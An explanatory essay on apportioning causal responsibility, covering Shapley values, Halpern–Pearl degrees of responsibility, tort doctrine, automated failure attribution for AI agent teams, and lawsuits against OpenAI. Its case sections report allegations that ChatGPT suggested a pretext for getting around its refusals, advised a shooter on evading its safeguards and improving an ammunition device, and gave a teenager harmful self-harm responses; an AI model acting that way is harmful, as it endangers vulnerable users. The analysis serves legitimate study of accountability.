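Dividing a fixed sum among the factors requires shares that add up to one. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, has this property. The calculation starts with none of the factors present and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A factor's share is the fraction of orders in which the harm first occurs when that factor is added.

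| Order of arrival | Factor that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| P, D, M | D |
| P, M, D | M |
| D, P, M | P |
| D, M, P | P |
| M, P, D | P |
| M, D, P | P |

P completes the harm in four of the six orders, and D and M each complete it in one, so the shares are P = 2/3, D = 1/6 and M = 1/6. The orders are only a way of averaging and do not represent the sequence in which things happened. An irrelevant factor, such as the repainting of the offices, never completes the harm, so its share is zero.

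A factor's share can change because of what someone else did. If the employee had been honest, P and D would both have been necessary, and each would have had a share of 1/2. The employee's dishonesty therefore cuts the share of the managers' decision from 1/2 to 1/6, although the managers did exactly the same thing, and raises the share of the early launch from 1/2 to 2/3. If the shares determined what people paid, the managers would pay much less because the employee was dishonest.

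The degree of responsibility shows how close a factor came to being decisive, given everything else that happened, while the Shapley value shows how to split one harm among its factors if every order of arrival counts equally. Neither measures blame, because the formula for the harm contains nothing about honesty, knowledge or duty. Swapping D and M leaves the formula unchanged, so any measure that uses only the formula must give the managers and the dishonest employee the same number. Both also give the highest number to the early launch, which broke no rule.

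### Whether causation comes in degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether one factor can be more of a cause than another. Michael Moore thinks it can, and that people who contribute less are less responsible. In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees try to make the idea precise by building on the NESS test. A simple count along these lines would use the two minimal sufficient sets in the launch example, {P, D} and {P, M}. P appears in both sets, and D and M appear in one each, so P's share is 1/2 and D and M have 1/4 each.

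Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that defendants should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. In *When Machines Break the Law*, Morales wants courts to apply this principle to AI and divide liability among datasets, algorithms, human operators and AI systems themselves, but does not calculate any shares.

Chockler and Halpern treat causation as all-or-nothing and responsibility as a matter of degree, which avoids part of the dispute over whether one factor can be more of a cause than another. In cases where every factor was necessary, such as the dragging in San Francisco, a sceptic can ask what it would mean for the hit-and-run driver to be more of a cause than the robotaxi's software. Dekker makes much the same objection to root causes.

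Degrees of causation are hard to pin down even when the causes come in measurable amounts, where degrees seem most natural. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. With these amounts fixed, which company is a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause under the modified definition. If it takes 50, the companies are a cause only as a pair.

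The sceptics seem right that there is no single quantity to measure. The managers' decision gets 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6, depending on the method, and no further fact about the incident would show which is correct. The numbers are still useful to someone who has a definite question that one of the methods answers.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Halpern accepts that two closely related models can give different causes and that there may be no "right" model. He sees this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. But in a lawsuit, the parties would have strong financial reasons to prefer particular models.

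Suppose the employee's lawyers hire an expert who adds a variable B, meaning that the concealment did harm without the managers' help. The expert writes B = M and not D, and H = P and (D or B). This model predicts the same outcome as the original formula for all eight combinations of P, D and M. But B was actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, D becomes a cause by itself and M is no longer part of one, so the employee's degree of responsibility falls from 1/2 to 0.

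Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, started by lightning and an arsonist's match, and defends the result. Halpern thinks someone who includes such a variable must care whether the fire was due to the lightning in particular. That reasoning is reasonable for a researcher choosing a question, but it would be a poor defence in court. The expert's model has the same structure as the wrong-dose model, but in the wrong-dose case logs showed that one fault reached the patient first. Without such logs, the expert has assumed the conclusion, and no experiment that varies only P, D and M could reveal this.

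Shapley shares also depend on how finely the modeller divides the factors. Suppose we split the early launch into setting the date and refusing to move it, both of which were necessary. Each part gets 5/12, so their combined share is 5/6 instead of 2/3, and the managers and the employee now get 1/12 each. The split does not change the degrees of responsibility.

Halpern also describes a refinement that considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. If rushed launches are routine in the industry, a world without one may be less normal, in which case P is no longer counted as a cause. D and M still count if it is normal to heed safety objections and report failed tests. Many people would find this result more natural than one that puts the early launch first. However, Halpern admits that a modeller can remove any cause by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. Legal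 standards can limit this choice. For instance, if the law sets a minimum strength for seat belts, a weaker belt is abnormal even if the manufacturer's expert disagrees.

### Finding the agent that failed

Researchers have begun to automate attribution for teams of AI agents, which are language models that pass work to one another and use tools such as web browsers. The record of a team's work can contain many steps, and an early mistake may not become visible until the end.

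*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. The best early methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time.

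Scores have since risen considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes from step to step before identifying the agent and step at fault. In October 2026 it reported scores of 72.3 per cent for agents and 52.7 per cent for steps on Who&When. Its best scores were 85.4 per cent for agents and 80.3 per cent for steps on 300 text records from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers plant one known error in each run. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

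These benchmarks are a poor guide to joint causes because they allow only one culprit per failure. In Who&When, the right answer is the earliest "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Under this definition, correcting a mistake also means correcting the actions that follow it. Suppose the managers and the employee were AI agents, and that launching early did not count as a mistake. If the managers overruled the objection first, correcting that would also undo the later concealment, so the managers would be the culprits. If the concealment came first, the employee would be the culprit, even though the formula for the harm is the same in both cases.

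Language models are much worse at finding every fault than at finding one. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports that on the AEGIS benchmark, GPT-5.5's first choice was a real fault 67.9 per cent of the time, but it found the exact set of faults only 8.3 per cent of the time. The paper's own method, which models how errors spread between agents, raised these figures to 89.7 and 46.8 per cent, but it still missed a fault or wrongly blamed an agent more than half the time.

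Most of these methods also work only from the written record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators cannot tell from a record whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want them to return the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected factor and run it again.

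They also found that investigators can easily restore a state incorrectly without noticing. They saved a simulated system at 24 points and restored five copies of each, with tools that failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 points matched the original run. Investigators should therefore compare a replay with the original run, because comparing replays with each other can miss the problem. The experiment used no language model and the final scores never differed, so it does not show how often such errors would change an attribution.

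### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system that combines replay with the measures above. It is meant for groups of AI agents and robots whose joint decisions might injure someone, and it works in several stages:

1. Each agent signs its messages cryptographically, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages so that later changes are detectable.
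2. After an incident, Audita checks whether the effect of each message actually happened and reached the outcome. It drops messages that fail this check, which removes pre-empted causes such as the concealed test in the wrong-dose case.
3. It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and required actions that nobody took, and grades each cause. The grade is 1 divided by the number of factors in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. The pair of D and M has two members and needs nothing held fixed, so each gets 1/2.
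4. It reruns the incident without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

The result has separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence. It can therefore show that an agent broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or caused the outcome without breaking a rule.

Du and Chen prove that their causes match those of the NESS test in "monotone" models, in which adding a factor never prevents the harm. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) had already given conditions under which an earlier Halpern–Pearl definition agrees with a version of NESS. The launch example shows how the newer proof works. Its minimal sufficient sets are {P, D} and {P, M}, and a minimal cause is a group that includes at least one member of every such set and no unnecessary factors. P is in both sets, so it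 is a minimal cause by itself. Without P, both D and M are needed, so together they form the other minimal cause. The factors that belong to some minimal cause are therefore exactly those that pass the NESS test. The wrong-dose model is not monotone, because W prevents C, but Audita's second stage removes the concealed test before this can affect the result.

In one experiment, researchers planted faults while a team of language models solved school mathematics problems. They measured each method's error as the total gap between the degrees of responsibility it assigned and the correct ones. The average error was 0.589 for a language model acting as a judge, 0.223 for Shapley values, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that does not need the right answers to the problems. On a second benchmark, which Du and Chen based on 42 public reports of robot accidents, Audita's error was zero on every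 type of incident.

Those figures favor Audita because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers with the same measure of responsibility that Audita uses. By that standard, even perfectly calculated Shapley shares for the launch example would be wrong by 1/3 on each factor. The experiments show that Audita can compute its measure, but not that the measure is the best one. Shapley values also came closer to the correct answers than Audita did when the team used the smallest of the three language models tested.

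The results for accidents with no culprit are more convincing, since they depend less on the choice of measure. Audita assigned no blame in 300 such cases. The language-model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "NONE".

Separating breach from causation also protects agents that followed the rules. In 600 simulated attacks, a malicious agent with a valid signature made an innocent agent a cause of the harm. Audita classified the innocent agent as a cause but not as culpable in all 600. But its findings on breach depend on the duties that someone registered beforehand. When Du and Chen changed only those duties, its culpability findings changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

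Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions: the system can be rerun exactly, all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. Commercial models that run on a provider's servers often do not meet the first, and Audita then gives only statistical support for a cause. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign any blame wrongly. On the Who&When records, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the judges. All the evidence so far comes from simulations and software, not physical robots.

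### Computation, meetings and motives

Exact answers take much longer to compute as the number of factors grows. Halpern proves that checking whether a single factor is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows very fast in the worst cases. Du and Chen found that Audita's time roughly doubled with each additional candidate, from about one second for 8 candidates to about one minute for 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take roughly seven weeks. This is a problem for long records of AI agents, but an inquiry into a company's decisions may have only a dozen serious candidates, which a computer can handle in seconds.

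In the launch example, getting the facts into the model is the harder problem. If everything were on record, Audita's format would suit the case well and be more informative than any single number. It would report the early launch as a cause with a degree of 1 and no breach. The concealment would have a degree of 1/2 and a breach, assuming the employee had a duty to report the test. The managers' decision would also have a degree of 1/2, and whether it was a breach would depend on how much authority the company had given the safety team.

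But the managers may have overruled the objection in a meeting that nobody recorded, and the employee was trying to leave no record. Commercial pressure may have reached the company's staff through sales targets, a rival's announcement and remarks in a corridor, none of which is a signed message with reasons listed.

Investigators also cannot rerun people's decisions. Engineers can test how the assistant would have answered after another two months of work, but they cannot test whether the company would have used those months to fix it. An investigator has to judge that from emails, interviews and how the managers handled earlier warnings, and must use the same evidence to judge how they would have reacted to an honest test report. The calculation can be no more accurate than these judgments.

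## Safety disputes, misconduct and commercial pressure as causes

The launch example treats an overruled objection, a concealed test failure and an early launch as factors that are either present or absent. Before investigators can apply a causal test to a real company, they have to decide what the absence of each factor would mean. This is easy for the concealed failure, because the employee could have reported it. It is harder for a disagreement among staff, and hardest for commercial pressure, because every company faces some.

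### Overruled objections

When harm follows a safety dispute, the possible cause is the decision to overrule the objection, not the dispute itself. In the launch example, if the safety team had kept quiet, the managers would have launched on the same day and the patient would have received the same bad advice. To test whether the managers' decision was a cause, an investigator has to ask what they would have done if they had accepted the objection. They might have blocked all questions about doses, which would have prevented some injuries, or added a warning that users would have ignored.

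Sometimes people with authority never take in an objection, so they don't overrule it. An Uber employee, for instance, emailed a warning days before one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In such cases, the investigator has to imagine both that someone read the warning properly and that they acted on it. The second assumption is often more doubtful.

A dispute can also be evidence of negligence, which depends partly on what the defendant knew or should have known. A written objection can show that the managers knew of a danger, but it is weaker evidence if it concerned a different danger from the one that caused the harm. A warning about wrong doses does little to prove that the managers knew about dangerous drug combinations. An objection is also weaker evidence if the safety team had opposed every launch for three years and most of those launches harmed nobody. After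 an accident, people search the files for warnings that came true and seldom count the others.

Courts and journalists who treat every overruled objection as proof of recklessness give companies a reason to avoid recording objections. Without those records, the next incident would be harder to investigate and possibly more likely.

### Misconduct and the scope of liability

Misconduct, like any other act, can cause harm only if it comes before the harm. Cruise's false report to the regulator, for example, came after the injury and so could not have caused it. Misconduct is special in law because one person's wrong may relieve someone else of liability. A later act that does this is called a superseding cause. It relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability even though the earlier wrong was a factual cause of the harm.

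*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives an old example, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* A railway negligently spilled gasoline into a street, and a man's match set it alight. The court held that the railway was liable if the man had only been lighting a cigar, because the fire was then foreseeable, but not if he had lit the gasoline on purpose.

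Most American courts have since stopped treating deliberate wrongdoing as a special category and use one of two closely related tests. Under the foreseeability test, the court asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected a later act of this general kind, even if the details were unpredictable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed into a badly protected construction site and hit a worker. The contractor could hardly have predicted the seizure, but a car entering the site was an obvious danger, and the court left foreseeability to the jury.

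Under the scope-of-risk test, which the Third Restatement prefers, the court lists the risks that made the defendant's conduct negligent and asks whether the harm was one of them. The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on someone's foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was negligent because the child might shoot someone. The hunter would be liable if the child had shot someone, but he is not liable for the broken toe, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop a heavy object.

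Courts usually define the risks broadly. Suppose the assistant in the launch example gives dangerous advice about a very rare pair of drugs. That risk alone might not have justified a delay. Under what the *Texas Law Review* article calls the "array-of-risks" approach, it is enough that the advice belongs to the wider group of dangerous answers that did justify a delay.

The order of events matters in the launch example. If an outside laboratory hid the failed test before the managers overruled the safety team, the concealment cannot supersede their decision, because it was not a later act. It may still help the managers, because it gave them less reason to think the assistant was dangerous. If the laboratory hid the failure after they had decided, the managers can argue that its dishonesty supersedes their carelessness. That argument is weak, because overruling the objection was negligent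 precisely because patients might receive dangerous advice, and a patient did. The managers would have a better argument if someone at the laboratory had used the confusion of the launch to steal patients' records. If the person who hid the test is the company's own employee, the doctrine of superseding cause helps the company little, since employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

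A later party that discovers a danger and deals with it badly may take over responsibility for it. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign, and the township put it back at the side of the road, where it was less visible. The court held that the township's careless repair relieved the farmer of liability for a later crash. By the same reasoning, a hospital that learned of the assistant's failed test and wrote its own inadequate filter might relieve the laboratory of liability.

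*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* rejects some commentators' suggestion that an AI system's own unpredictable behaviour could count as a superseding cause. Its reason is that *Derdiarian* does not require anyone to foresee exactly how harm comes about. That seems right, because a developer that knows its product is unpredictable has foreseen the relevant problem.

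### Commercial pressure and its alternative

A claim that commercial pressure caused a harm is unclear until somebody says what would have happened without the pressure. With no commercial pressure at all, a company whose AI medical assistant injured a patient might never have built it. By that standard, pressure is a cause of nearly every injury from a commercial product. A more useful comparison changes as little as possible, for example by supposing that the same company launched the same assistant three months later.

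Even then, the three months might not have helped. Engineers might have repeated the kind of test that had already missed the fault, and the patient might meanwhile have used a rival company's assistant, which could have been better or worse.

A delay can also prevent a particular injury by accident. Suppose the patient asked for advice two weeks after the launch, and the company would have spent the extra three months on advertising. If the launch had been delayed, this patient would have had no assistant to ask, so the early launch passes the but-for test. But some other patient would have received the same bad answer three months later. The same problem arose in the Pennsylvania case *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lawful speed the streetcar would have been somewhere else, but the court did not treat the speeding as a cause of the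 accident, because it did not make the tree fall. Likewise, an early launch is a serious candidate for blame only if the extra time would have made the assistant safer.

### Pressure as a common cause

The original launch example leaves open why the managers overruled the objection and why the employee hid the failed test. Suppose now that pressure made them do it. The managers would have listened if they had not been racing a rival, and the employee would have reported the failure if the deadline had not been so close. Using the same letters as before:

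D = P

M = P

H = P and (D or M)

Removing the pressure now also removes the overruling and the concealment, so the harm does not occur. Removing only the overruling or only the concealment does not prevent the harm, because either one is enough to cause it when combined with the early launch. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives H = P.

The but-for test gives the same results as in the original example, but giving up the early launch now has a different effect. In the original, the company would still have had managers who dismissed warnings and an employee who hid bad results, and they might have hurt someone the next time. In the new version, it would have had neither problem. But if it dismissed the employee and kept the pressure, the next employee would hide bad results too.

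A report that lists the pressure, the overruling and the concealment as three equal causes therefore counts the pressure more than once, first by name and again through each of its effects. It would be the same mistake to count a rainstorm, the slippery road and the driver's blurred view as three separate causes of a crash. Removing the pressure would remove all of the danger in this example, but readers of the report might expect to remove a third of it by stopping the concealment, which would remove none.

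In practice, pressure makes bad decisions more likely but not certain. Suppose the early date is harmless in itself, so pressure can cause harm only by changing what people do. Suppose also that harm follows if either the managers overrule the objection or the employee hides the failure. Under pressure, each of these has an independent 50 per cent chance of happening. Without pressure, each chance is 10 per cent.

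| Change to the company | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| Remove the pressure | 19% | 56 points |
| Prevent the overruling only | 50% | 25 points |
| Prevent the concealment only | 50% | 25 points |

The three reductions add up to 106 points, but there were only 75 points of risk to remove. Removing commercial pressure lowers the risk by 56 points only by preventing overruling and concealment, so adding that figure to the other two counts the same prevented harm twice.

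Listing only the pressure would also be a mistake. Preventing both the overruling and the concealment would eliminate the risk in this version even if the pressure continued, and a company might find that easier than changing its market. Many employees with tight deadlines still report failed tests, and pressure is not a legal excuse unless it amounts to something like duress.

Investigators need evidence to tell whether commercial pressure caused both the safety dispute and the misconduct. They can check how the same managers treated objections when no rival was close, and whether the same employee had hidden results before. If the employee had also concealed failures on projects with little commercial pressure, the misconduct probably had a separate cause, perhaps fear of a particular supervisor or an attempt to cover up a personal mistake. If the investigators conclude that pressure caused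 both, a diagram with arrows from pressure to the other two factors would show this more clearly than a list.

### Why people blame the unusual act

Most people who heard the launch example would probably say that the employee's concealment was "the cause". Hart and Honoré's explanation in *Causation in the Law* is that people treat normal circumstances as mere conditions and pick out as the cause either a departure from them or a voluntary human act. People blame a fire on a dropped cigarette rather than on oxygen, but in a laboratory that has to keep oxygen out, they would blame the oxygen. The choice also depends on who is asking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food agency blames the government for failing to store grain.

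The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe developed the idea in *Cause and Norm* (2009) and tested it on ordinary people. One of their stories concerns a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both do, people mostly say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although it required both wires. In an earlier experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one of the last pens, and the receptionist then has nothing to write with. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem.

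According to Hitchcock and Knobe, this habit is useful because it directs attention to what we should change. It makes more sense to keep the red wire away from the battery than to redesign the machine. Under their theory, the thing to change in the launch example is the concealment.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries that separate it from bankruptcy, unbearable workloads and accidents. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork, so both move the organisation towards accidents. They often cannot see how close they are, because there are several safeguards and weakening one usually has no visible effect. An AI company might cut its testing from eight weeks to four without any trouble, and then treat four weeks as normal when someone proposes two.

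When an accident happens, investigators find a person who did something slightly unusual. Rasmussen thought that preventing that one act would have done little good, because some other ordinary variation in behaviour would soon have set off an accident instead. His main example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with bow doors that a crew member had failed to close. But the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the loading had each made decisions that left less room for such a mistake, and none of them could see how all these decisions fitted together.

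Rasmussen's argument is strong as advice about prevention. It exposes a weakness in the idea that the abnormal act is the best thing to change, because once rushed launches are normal in an industry, people stop noticing them as a cause just when they are doing the most damage. The argument explains less about a single incident. Companies were under pressure before many launches that hurt nobody, so pressure alone cannot explain why this launch went wrong. The claim that another accident would soon have happened is also hard to check. Anyone who makes it should be able to point to near misses, shrinking test periods or earlier concealments. Without such evidence, blaming "commercial pressure" can become a way to avoid naming the person who hid the test.

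### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit against OpenAI includes rough counterparts to all the factors in the launch example. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. They also accuse the company of concealing that the model's safeguards weaken in long conversations.

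The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that the company cut the testing because it wanted to beat Google. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), he made a but-for claim, promising to show a jury that Adam would be alive if not for OpenAI's and Altman's decisions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit over another death, links the factors more explicitly. It alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and rushed the launch because he feared that OpenAI was falling behind. On this account, pressure led to the overruling, so listing both as independent causes would double count.

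The early launch is difficult to treat as a cause by itself, because the family says Adam's conversations with ChatGPT began in September 2024. If OpenAI had released exactly the same model three months later, in August, he would still have had access to it. The family therefore needs to show that OpenAI would have used the extra time to make the model safer.

More testing of the same kind might not have helped. The family relies on a document that OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. It shows that GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests that asked a single harmful question, but 73.5 per cent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-question tests before the launch. If so, three more months of those tests could have produced the same perfect score. A better comparison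 is with a launch after long-conversation tests, but the family would need evidence that the staff who asked for more time would have run them. According to the complaint, the staff wanted that time to look for misuse and harm in general, so their request is weaker evidence that managers knew about this particular danger.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family claims OpenAI concealed this weakness, but does not say whether the company discovered it during the shortened testing or in the months after the launch. If it found out only afterwards, concealment cannot have caused the launch, though it may have kept the model on the market or kept parents from learning of the risk before April 2025.

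The family may find it easier to support another allegation, about the instructions OpenAI gave the model. The complaint says that until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content, and that five days before the launch, the company replaced them with instructions to let users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support and not to leave the conversation. OpenAI may have had a sensible reason for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis alone. But experts can at least compare the model's answers under the old and new instructions.

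OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 filing, it argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and it pointed to ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help (Claims Journal, 2025). It also said that the family had quoted his chats selectively (OpenAI, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). These arguments concern factual cause. If a jury concluded that he would probably have died anyway, the family's claim would fail the but-for test, whatever Altman had decided about the launch.

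Another part of the defence concerns Adam's conduct. According to Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, OpenAI attributed the death to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. It cited terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid all users to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many claims over content that other people provide. This defence is a claim of immunity and does not depend on what caused the death.

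The argument that the use was unforeseeable looks weak, because OpenAI's own rules on self-harm forbid it. The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, and that ChatGPT suggested the pretext he used to get around its refusals. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes Edelson's reply that Adam had used the chatbot in the way OpenAI programmed it to act.

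Foreseeability does not settle the case, because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause in many negligence claims. They make exceptions for defendants such as hospitals and jails that have a duty to protect the person. Judge Richard Posner, quoted in *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, explained that a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient carefully cannot blame the suicide, just as a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger. The scope-of-risk test leads to the same result, because suicide is the danger that a duty to protect users in crisis would require OpenAI to guard against. The harder issue is whether a chatbot company has such a duty to someone it has never met. If a jury decides that both sides were at fault, the misuse argument could reduce what OpenAI pays without defeating the claim.

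The family also claims that ChatGPT was a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that this is a strict liability claim, which depends on whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The reasons for a defect matter much less to this claim, so a company could be liable for a dangerous product whether it rushed its testing or tested carefully for a year. The evidence about Google, the overruled staff and the launch date matters more to the negligence claim and to any request for punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct.

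No court has yet ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. A California court has coordinated the case with other mental health cases against OpenAI. The group included 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

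### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but it did not alert the police, and she opened another account. The victims' families allege that OpenAI had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). People inside the company reportedly disagreed about whether to tell the police. Thirty lawsuits from September 2026 also accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026).

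The possible cause is the decision not to call the police, rather than the internal disagreement, which put no one in danger. The alternative to that decision was a call in June 2025. To find that a call would have prevented the shooting, a court would have to conclude that the police would have taken it seriously, that they would have had the legal power to act, and that the effect would have lasted until February. Each step is uncertain. If, purely for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the call would have had about a 34 per cent chance of preventing the shooting, which is not enough to satisfy the but-for test.

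The executives' motives matter for blame but do not change this calculation. The police would have known just as little whether the executives kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, to protect users' privacy, or because they thought the threat was not serious. The plaintiffs would also have to say what a company unconcerned about its image would have done with all the other accounts it flagged, since reporting every alarming conversation would send the police many false alarms.

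The dispute is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The ban makes it harder for OpenAI to claim the same ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, but it does not prove that anyone at the company knew of a specific plan. OpenAI can also still argue that it had no duty to report what it knew, because the law imposes such duties only in special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI's position differs because ChatGPT is not a therapist and the company did not have an identified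 victim to warn.

Whether the shooter's crime is a superseding cause again depends largely on whether OpenAI had a duty. If it had a duty to report credible threats of violence, the purpose of that duty was to prevent violence, so OpenAI cannot escape liability merely because violence followed. Without a duty, OpenAI would not need a superseding cause to avoid liability. Some courts still give extra weight to crimes by third parties. In *Kent v. Commonwealth*, a Massachusetts court decided that a parole board was not liable after a murderer it had released shot a police officer.

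If ChatGPT itself helped the shooter, the plaintiffs could base their case on an act by OpenAI's product and not only on the company's silence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes reports in *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device she had made, advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards. Even if the reports are accurate, the plaintiffs would still have to show that this help contributed to the deaths, which is more plausible for practical advice about a weapon she used than for praise.

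In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company pointed to the role of local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI was arguing about where to hold a trial, but its argument also indicates whom it might blame at one. Failures by those institutions would not by themselves clear the company, because several omissions can all be causes of the same deaths.

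The litigation has grown since the first seven suits in April. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported that the provincial government is now suing OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. The Canadian Press (2026), in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, reported that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. In doing so he accepted that OpenAI should have called them, but this does not amount to accepting that a call would have saved anyone.

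There is no finding on negligence or causation so far. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, but held back those about weapons and explosives. Corley described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue in the cases. The conversations should help show whether those responses contributed to the attack. Evidence about what the police would have done with a warning will have to come mostly from British Columbia, and OpenAI has cited the location of witnesses and records as a reason to hold the trials there.

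## How incident databases record causes

Few AI incidents reach a court. For most of the rest, the only public account of the causes may be an entry in an incident database. Editors, researchers or a language model compile these entries from news reports.

### From news story to coded entry

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The arrest is Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from public sources and do not investigate events themselves.

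A news story enters the database as a report, which an editor attaches to an existing incident or uses to create a new one. Atherton and McGregor set five conditions for a new incident: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. A later article, lawsuit or recall about the same event counts as another report on the existing incident.

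When the editors call a system "implicated", they mean that the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without it. This is the but-for test, which can miss a cause when another factor would have produced the same harm anyway. The guide calls the test only "usually sufficient", which leaves some room for judgment.

The editors apply the test only to the AI system. The mistranslation in Incident 72 passes easily. The editors do not have to answer whether the police would have arrested the man if an Arabic speaker had checked the post first, though that question is just as reasonable. In the launch example, they would test the medical assistant, but not the early launch, the overruled objection or the concealed test failure.

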